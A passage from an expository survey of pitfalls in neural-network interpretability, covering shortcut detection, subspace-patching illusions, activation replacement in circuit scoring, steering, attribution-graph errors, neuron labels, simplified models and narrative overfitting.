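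To study such failures, they needed models whose shortcuts they knew. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They confirmed that a model relied on the signal with a spurious score:

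$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x + s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, $x + s$ is the image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. The score is the proportion of images that switch to class $j$ when the signal is added. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and models scoring below 0.1 on every signal counted as normal.

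The researchers then tested heat maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered to the model. For a model that relies on the tag, a perfect map would highlight only the tag. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to this ideal, where 1 is identical. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison.

On the dog photographs, the maps barely distinguished models that relied on the tag from normal models. Maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, and maps from normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81. With the simplest method, the normal model's maps matched the tag more closely (0.76) than those of the model that relied on it (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred-background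 shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that measures how much a prediction depends on concepts chosen by the user. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user included them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the user left them out, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same as in a normal model.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without an explanation, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4. Among participants who didn't know that there might be a shortcut, each of the three types of explanation lowered the median to 3, which was more cautious but not a rejection of the model. When participants knew about possible shortcuts, only the concept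 method lowered the median to 2.

These experiments tested three families of explanation on image classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. The difficulty with unknown shortcuts is more general, because most of the tests work only if someone already suspects the right signal. Even the spurious score, which detects reliance on the tag without using an explanation, requires someone to think of adding a tag.

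## Interventions that create the effect they are meant to reveal

Researchers usually guard against spurious correlates by changing a network's activations. But this shows how the altered network behaves, while the claim is usually about the network running on ordinary text. The change can trigger self-repair, which hides a component's role. It can also give a component a role it doesn't normally have.

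### An inert part and a dormant part

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. To patch from sentence A into sentence B along a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher moves B's activation along $v$ until it lies as far along that direction as A's does:

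$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was in B.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is −1 on sentence A and 1 on sentence B, but it is inert because no later part of the network uses it. Later parts do add the second number to the output, but it is dormant because it is 0 on every ordinary sentence. The component's activations are therefore (−1, 0) on A and (1, 0) on B, and it contributes nothing to the output in either case.

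Now patch from A into B along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which points equally towards both numbers. A lies at −0.71 along this direction and B at 0.71, so B has to move by −1.41. That takes 1 off each of its numbers and leaves (0, −1). The dormant number is no longer zero, and the output falls by 1. Patching either number alone, or both of them in full, has no effect:

| Patched from A into B | Resulting activation | Contribution to the output |
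|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The inert number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |

A patch works only along a direction in which the two sentences' activations differ and a change can affect the output. The inert number provides the difference and the dormant number provides the effect, so patching along a mixture of the two works, although patching either one alone does not.

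Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small. In the name task, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information to the name movers in later layers about which position to avoid. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found it contributes little. Its 3,072 neurons feed into a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are inert.

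They searched this MLP for the position signal using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as predicted. They also searched the residual stream just after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through. The table shows how much of the gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed on new sentences. A figure above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average, and a negative figure means that the gap grew.

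| Location | Trained direction | Direction without its inert part | Whole location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "inert" part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect where the name mover heads attend. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when its inert part is removed, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP even improves the model's performance slightly.

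In a further test, Makelov and colleagues ran the search on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The search found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction in the real MLP is therefore poor evidence about what that layer learned, since the search seems to find one in a layer at that position whatever its weights.

### Whether it is an illusion

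Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024).

The main argument uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, the second is dormant because it is normally 0, and the third carries the signal. Patching the third number from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, and patching along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally does the same.

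Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the faithful direction and the mixture as illusory. But the faithful direction, (0, 0, 1), also has an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose second and third numbers cancel in the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. The test used to reject the MLP direction would therefore also reject the faithful direction.

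The remainder in this calculation has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling it to that length makes the patch move the output all the way to 5, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse, but here it removes the failure. The test still can't separate the two directions in the toy network, because the illusory mixture leaves a remainder in the same direction and also passes. A network with a single output has only one direction that affects the output, so removing the inert part always leaves that direction. GPT-2's MLP writes 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

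Wu and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that real inputs can also move activations along inert dimensions. A direction that the network really uses may therefore have a large inert part, so an intervention's reliance on such a part is a warning sign of an illusion but not proof.

They also object that the MLP patch hardly worked, since it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas other studies with the same method reach about 85%. They read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. But the patch also removed 47% of the average gap, which was about 3.3 logits. That cuts the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27:1 to 6:1, so the percentage doesn't exaggerate the effect here, as it can when the gap is small. For example, moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the gap and changes no answer. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write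 the position signal and three read it, so we shouldn't expect a patch to any one component to change the answer.

The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction that has to work on only one pair can force the answer it was trained to produce, so its success would be weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

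A deeper disagreement is about which description of the network is correct. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's axes makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. By the same reasoning, GPT-2's MLP might contain two position signals that normally cancel, and the patch might have separated them. They think this is unlikely, because such signals would have to cancel almost perfectly in almost every MLP between two communicating components. The result with the random MLP supports their view, since training can't have put a pair of signals there.

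The two sides agree about the mechanism more than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, interchange-intervention accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in layer 8's MLP, and they concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about position. Both sides therefore reject the claim that this MLP provides the name movers with information about which name to avoid. A researcher who saw only the 46.7% might well have made that claim, and "illusion" is a fair word for the mistake. Wu and colleagues are still right that the direction's effect on the output is a real property of the network.

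### How common the problem is

Patches often produce activations that no ordinary input would. Suppose a network's activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that enough patches of this kind will produce points outside any region except a box aligned with the axes. They also observed activations outside their normal region with three common methods.

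Pushing activations outside their normal range does no harm if the departure doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't measure. A hidden pathway undermines claims about how the network normally works, but not claims about what it can be made to do.

Because nobody knows all the pathways in a real model, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added known ones to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' behaviour. Switching them off after a successful patch showed whether the patch had depended on them.

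In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of the trained search's successes. The search was trained to find any direction that produced the right output, and the planted pathways were an easy way to produce it. They also had a large effect, since pushing one slightly past its threshold could shift the gap between the two answers by about 3 logits.

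Measuring the patched activation's distance from normal ones didn't expose the problem, because on this task, patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than patches that worked properly.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen tested Qwen2.5-7B on matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, and barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the remaining successes appeared to depend on such neurons. These results suggest the problem is uncommon in ordinary use of the smaller models. The true rates could be higher, though, because the check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only their combination is unusual.

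### What replaces the rest of the network

A test of a whole circuit changes far more of the network than a patch to one direction. The researcher has to replace the signals from everything outside the circuit with something, and the usual choices are zero, an average and a value from another input. Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs 9 when the repeated name comes first and 11 when it comes second:

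- **Zero replacement** supplies 0. This removes the information about order, but it also removes the usual level of about 10, on which later components may depend.
- **Mean replacement** supplies 10. The level is right and the information is gone, but the component never produces a 10 on any real sentence.
- **Resampled replacement** supplies 9 or 11, copied from a run on another sentence. Each value is normal in itself, but it may contradict the rest of the sentence being tested.

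Whatever value the researcher supplies, the components inside the circuit receive altered inputs and compute different activations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion and ask whether it can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one.

They gave each circuit two scores. Its faithfulness, $F$, measures how close its output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts. Its behavioural score, $Q$, is the percentage of answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts. A pair of equally large circuits, B (better) and W (worse), is misranked if

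$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They first made pairs by swapping components in and out of published circuits. One of these is GPT-2 small's circuit for Greater-Than, the year-completion task mentioned earlier. (For this task, $Q$ counts valid completions instead of matching answers.) The table gives the percentage of pairs that $F$ misranked with each kind of replacement:

| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
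|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs with resampled values and 53.4% with zeros. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit gave 25.5 percentage points fewer valid completions on average.

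However, $Q$ is also the result of an intervention. Geng and colleagues measured it by running each circuit with resampled values in place of the rest of the network. The first column of the table therefore has an advantage, because its $F$ uses the same kind of replacement as $Q$. The other columns show that the choice of replacement can reverse a ranking, but they don't by themselves show that resampling gives the right one. This problem is unavoidable in principle, because a circuit can't run without some replacement for the missing signals.

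Small networks whose mechanisms are known in advance provide better evidence against replacing activations with zeros. In one such network, altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness than the true mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons with this method.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found in pretrained language models. Even with resampling for both scores, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order, depending on the method. The median loss from these errors was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300 test runs on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of five points or more. With gaps this small, many misrankings could come from chance differences between the two sets of prompts. Others are expected because $F$ compares whole sets of probabilities,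 while $Q$ is based only on the answer.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on both sets of prompts and meant a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the excluded signals to their full-model values on the same prompt. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made faithfulness favour the better circuit on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

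This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is less clear that they explain misranking in general, because Geng and colleagues chose persistent errors and allowed up to 50 attempts on each. They ran no matched random controls, so we can't tell how easily other changes of the same size would have reversed such close rankings. Restoration isn't a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

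### Steering as evidence

Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ is often the difference between average activations on two kinds of text, such as requests that a model refused and requests that it answered, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causal test for probes: if moving activations along a probe's direction consistently changes the behaviour, this is evidence that the corresponding representation influences it.

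This is true in a limited sense, because the result shows that the direction $v$ has an effect at that strength. But it doesn't show that activations normally move along $v$ when the model refuses, or that they move far enough to affect refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding a "control handle" from finding a variable that the model uses in its own computation.

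Interventions often give misleading results because they are too strong. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the models' natural changes in activation, and compared each vector meant for a particular task with other directions of the same size. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, while the others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09, so the direction clearly mattered. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors built for comparison had effects between 0.61 and 0.67, so testing the intended vector alone would have wrongly suggested that its direction was special.

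The same study then swapped the labels the models had to output, while leaving the underlying task unchanged. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. Swapping the labels did not reverse the effect of steering, though it should have if the vector had set the internal value from which the models work out their answer.

Steering is also poor evidence of where a network stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. Under a simple steering method, these heads looked very different from randomly chosen ones. The study then searched for the best possible change at each set of heads. The best change at the supposed truthfulness heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but the best changes at 16 random heads were often just as effective. Success at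 the chosen heads is therefore not evidence that truthfulness is located there.

Researchers who edit facts by changing a model's weights face the same difficulty. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or even the best choice. Makelov and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why edits work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated a standard editing method by changing a single direction in the MLP. When they removed the direction's inert part, the effect nearly disappeared. An edit can therefore create a route to the new answer without changing the route that produced the old one.

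The best direction for controlling a model may not be the best one for reading information from it. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a difference between average activations suppressed a 70-billion-parameter model's tool use far more strongly than a trained probe's direction did. Yet the stronger vector didn't correspond to any stable direction for the intention to use a tool. The study's hypothesis is that the prompt format concentrated the decision in one token, and that intervening there may be enough to control the behaviour even if the concept has no consistent direction.

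These results don't show that steering always works by an unnatural route. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how several kinds of steering vector make models refuse requests. Different vectors applied at the same layer acted through interchangeable circuits. The vectors also kept most of their effect with 85 to 96% of their entries removed, and some of the important entries were the same across methods.

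Such agreement makes it more likely that the vectors act on something the model already has. But Cheng and colleagues traced the circuits in steered models, and several methods could act through the same circuit even if the model seldom uses it without steering. To show that a model uses the direction in ordinary refusals, a researcher would need evidence from those refusals, such as whether they fail when the activation is prevented from moving along the direction as it normally would.

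## Explanations that are incomplete or hold only on the data used to find them

An intervention that works through a network's normal mechanism may still reveal only part of that mechanism. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) present evidence that the model reaches this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so an account that gives only the steps is true but incomplete.

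An explanation is incomplete if it omits part of the mechanism on the inputs the researcher studied. It has limited scope if it is accurate on those inputs but wrong on others. For example, the two-step account would have limited scope if the model recalled the capitals of Australian states in some other way.

As with the claim about the 26 heads of the name circuit, neither limitation is a fault if the claim stays within its evidence. If the evidence shows only that two steps contribute to one answer, "this is how the model recalls capitals" claims too much, because it also covers other routes and other prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that a paper with narrow, clearly bounded claims contributes more than one whose claims go beyond its evidence. Readers have to be able to apply the bounds in advance, as they can with "English sentences from these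 15 templates" but not with "typical sentences".

### When no permitted explanation fits

One cause of incompleteness is misspecification, the term in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* for cases where no permitted explanation fits well. Suppose a network takes two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and outputs their product. A researcher allows only explanations that add up a separate contribution from each input, of the form $ax_1 + bx_2 + c$. The average squared error is then

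$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1x_2 - ax_1 - bx_2 - c)^2\big] = 1 + a^2 + b^2 + c^2$$

The error is lowest, at 1, when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, so the best permitted explanation does no better than guessing 0 every time. To lower the error, the researcher has to allow explanations in which the inputs interact, because more data or a better search won't help.

The same thing happens with attribution graphs, the diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the answer about Dallas. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make these graphs by first training a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. They then replace the MLPs with it to get a "replacement model" built from readable features. The graph for a prompt shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. They fix every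 attention head's weights at the values from the original run so that these effects can be added together.

The graph therefore can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, that attention goes to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A larger set of features wouldn't supply this step, because this kind of graph can't represent it. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise omits how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

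The remedy is to allow a richer form of explanation, but not one so flexible that it can fit any network. As with the flexible alignment maps, such a fit would be no evidence about a particular network.

### What the features leave over

Even when the form is suitable, a sparse autoencoder or transcoder doesn't reproduce activations exactly. The activation $h$ is the sum of the reconstruction and an error:

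$$h = \hat{h} + \varepsilon$$

The features describe $\hat{h}$, but later layers take all of $h$ as input. Ameisen and colleagues tested how much this matters in an 18-layer language model. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate may be higher on easy text.

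To study a single prompt, the researchers add the errors back in, which makes the replacement model's output match the original's exactly. Because this guarantees the match, the match isn't evidence that the features explain the output. The useful measure is how much influence comes from the errors, which appear in the graph as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs. In one graph that the researchers present as representative, features and prompt words supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, weighting nodes by importance. But only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. The second figure is lower because losses compound. If a fifth of the input is missing at each step, only 64% of the influence remains after two steps.

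Researchers omit still more to make the graph readable. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the measure behind the 80% figure above. The default pruning setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70, and a stricter setting reduced them to 27 nodes and 0.58.

The error can also be concentrated where an explanation would be most valuable. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that in a small network, too, reconstruction error rose steadily and faithfulness fell as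 the inputs moved further from those used to train the sparse autoencoder, although the network itself hadn't changed.

### How often attribution graphs give an account

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published case studies from those successes, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

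This rough figure dates from March 2025 and covers one model and one version of the method. It measures how often researchers were satisfied with a graph, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because they could be satisfied with a wrong graph or dissatisfied with an accurate one that was too tangled to follow. The figure of a quarter therefore doesn't estimate how often the graphs are right, or imply that the other prompts have no intelligible mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues checked their case studies with interventions, so those have better support than satisfaction alone.

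An incomplete explanation limits what a researcher can conclude from finding nothing. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no dangerous reasoning in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed it.

It can be hard to tell whether an explanation is incomplete or holds only for some inputs. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found features for the rhyming word active before the model began the second line, as if it were planning ahead. They leave open two possibilities for the other half. The transcoder may have no features for the planned words, in which case the explanation is incomplete and a better transcoder would help. Or the model may not always plan, in which case the claim about planning holds only for some poems.

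### Averages that hide failures

The faithfulness score for the name circuit compared two averages, and a score of that kind can hide outright failures. Suppose a language model prefers the correct name by 3 logits on every sentence in the name task. A proposed circuit prefers it by 4 logits on 80% of the sentences and prefers the wrong name by 1 logit on the rest. The circuit's average is

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 3$$

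The explanation matches the model perfectly on average but gives the wrong name on a fifth of the sentences. Averaging the absolute differences across sentences would give 1.6 logits and reveal the mismatch.

Searching for a circuit can also hide variation. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each name-task prompt that three language models answered correctly. No single circuit covered all the prompts, and the circuits changed systematically with the prompt's structure. A search that averages over all the prompts may therefore mix different circuits, as it could when GPT-2 small matched verbs to nouns. The study traced only correct answers, so its circuits don't cover the models' mistakes.

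### One neuron, three interpretations

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and cases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing label that did not fit the top sentences in the other two.

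To see how common this was, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Random directions in BERT's activation space did just as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets. This undermines the labels more than the changes between datasets do, because it means a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to two facts about BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset needn't resemble those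 in another.

Some of the patterns carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity increased. They found such a trend in 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia datasets. In 5.9% of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in both. Unrelated trends would have agreed in about 3%, so the neurons seem to track some things consistently, though far fewer than one would infer from either dataset alone.

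Drawing examples from varied text is an obvious precaution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word and drew each set of top-activating examples from at least two collections of text. The paper acknowledges that these examples could still be misleading for a neuron that peaks in only one type of text.

### Simplified models outside their training conditions

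A label is a loose explanation, so it might fail on new text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that even explanations precise enough to run in place of the original computation can fail on new data.

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to complete strings of nested brackets of 20 types, up to 10 levels deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The second layer does this by attention, so the researchers simplified the queries and keys that control that attention, keeping only the few directions along which these vectors varied most.

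The simplified model with four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified model with eight dimensions failed on strings with brackets nested 11 and 12 levels deep, which the original could handle. Someone relying on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated what the original could do.

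Another simplification instead overstated the network's ability. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the position that already received the most. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

Larger models trained on Java code showed similar gaps. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed the models' predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was largest when the models were predicting words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in one of the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

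These failures probably begin as omissions. The directions along which activations vary most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to the computation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives the simple example of a network trained to output an easy property and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions of greatest variation preserved perfect accuracy on the easy property, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept. An explanation that omits the hard property loses little accuracy on data that seldom require it, so the omission shows only when the inputs change.

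### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Features that represent general concepts should, in principle, work better on new data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training probes on sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B and comparing them with ordinary probes trained on the raw activations. For eight of their 113 tasks, they changed the test data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than the ordinary ones on the changed data. They also did slightly worse on average on unchanged data, so the changes can't account for the whole difference.

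One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. It used eight features, including one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's score by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doing the same on a second task raised the score by 0.052, but the researchers concluded that the probe for a third task needed all eight features. Irrelevant features therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

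Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a network's internals on familiar data could reveal how it would treat unfamiliar data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$, the networks could learn either of two rules:

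$$\text{Counting: } o(n) = c(n) \qquad \text{Nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \geq c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

The rules agreed on every training string, and all the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

Some networks had an attention head that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head on familiar strings, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Such heads were present in 68% of all the networks that mostly followed the rule on new strings. When the researchers had already seen networks with the same depth, width and training penalty, predictions based only on these settings were better than predictions based on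 the heads. For new settings, the settings-based predictions were close to chance, while the heads remained moderately useful.

The presence of these heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but many of the heads didn't implement it. When Li and colleagues spread all the attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the rule less, as expected. Networks with the more common type followed it more, so those heads had been making the networks follow it less. The false claim that those heads implemented the rule would still have passed a test on unseen data.

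Ablation on familiar strings would also have been a poor guide to how the networks handle new ones. Making the attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often substantially changed how the networks classified new strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. At the extreme, 18 one-layer networks classified new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is a remnant of early training that the networks suppress on familiar inputs. An explanation based only on familiar inputs could therefore have accounted correctly for every answer without mentioning the rule.

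Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers should test explanations under controlled shifts, which keep the proposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. The new bracket strings are such a shift, because counting no longer gives the same answer as the nesting rule. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also argues for using a network's internals to predict its behaviour where labelled data are scarce, though it describes generalisation failures as still hard to detect.

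It is hard to know whether a shift in the inputs has left the mechanism intact. In Li and colleagues' networks, a quarter of the more common heads reversed their preference on the new strings and attended to positions they would normally have avoided. If a prediction fails after such a shift, the explanation may have been wrong, or it may have been right about a mechanism that works differently on the new inputs. To tell which, one has to examine the network's activations on the new inputs as well as its answers.

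## Narrative overfitting: when a story says more than the tests support

An explanation can hold on every input anyone tries and still include claims that no test has checked. Suppose that ablating a certain attention head makes a model worse at addition, whatever the length of the sum or the wording of the question, and a researcher reports that this head "carries the one". The ablation would have looked the same if the head copied digits or marked where the sum ended, so the result supports only the claim that the head contributes to addition. Testing more sums of the same mixture won't show which of these things the head does. The researcher needs a test whose result depends on carrying, such as comparing the ablation's effect on 21 + 34 with its effect on 27 + 34, which requires a carry.

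The comparison with statistical overfitting is fairly close. A curve with $n$ adjustable coefficients,

$$y = c_0 + c_1x + c_2x^2 + \dots + c_{n-1}x^{n-1}$$

can pass exactly through any $n$ points with different values of $x$. The perfect fit is guaranteed in advance, so it is no evidence that the curve is right, and the curve may go badly wrong between the points. A straight line that passes close to 20 points is better evidence because it could easily have missed them.

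A story about a neuron can overfit through the choices a researcher makes in telling it, even though it has no coefficients to count. Suppose 14 of the 20 texts that most strongly activate a neuron mention weddings. A researcher can print six of the 14, call the neuron a "wedding neuron" and dismiss the other six texts as noise. If the next batch includes graduations, the researcher can change the name to "ceremonies". Each choice is reasonable on its own, but a researcher who makes them all after seeing the data can fit a story to almost anything.

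### Prediction and accommodation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the traditional distinction, in which a consequence of a theory is an accommodation if it had already been verified when the theory was constructed, and a prediction if it had not. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, instead base the distinction on whether the theorist used the observation to formulate the theory. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

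This fits the way researchers search networks. Suppose no head in GPT-2 small has anything to do with some task, but chance makes each head appear to matter in 5% of experiments. If the results are independent, the probability that a search over $k$ heads turns up at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

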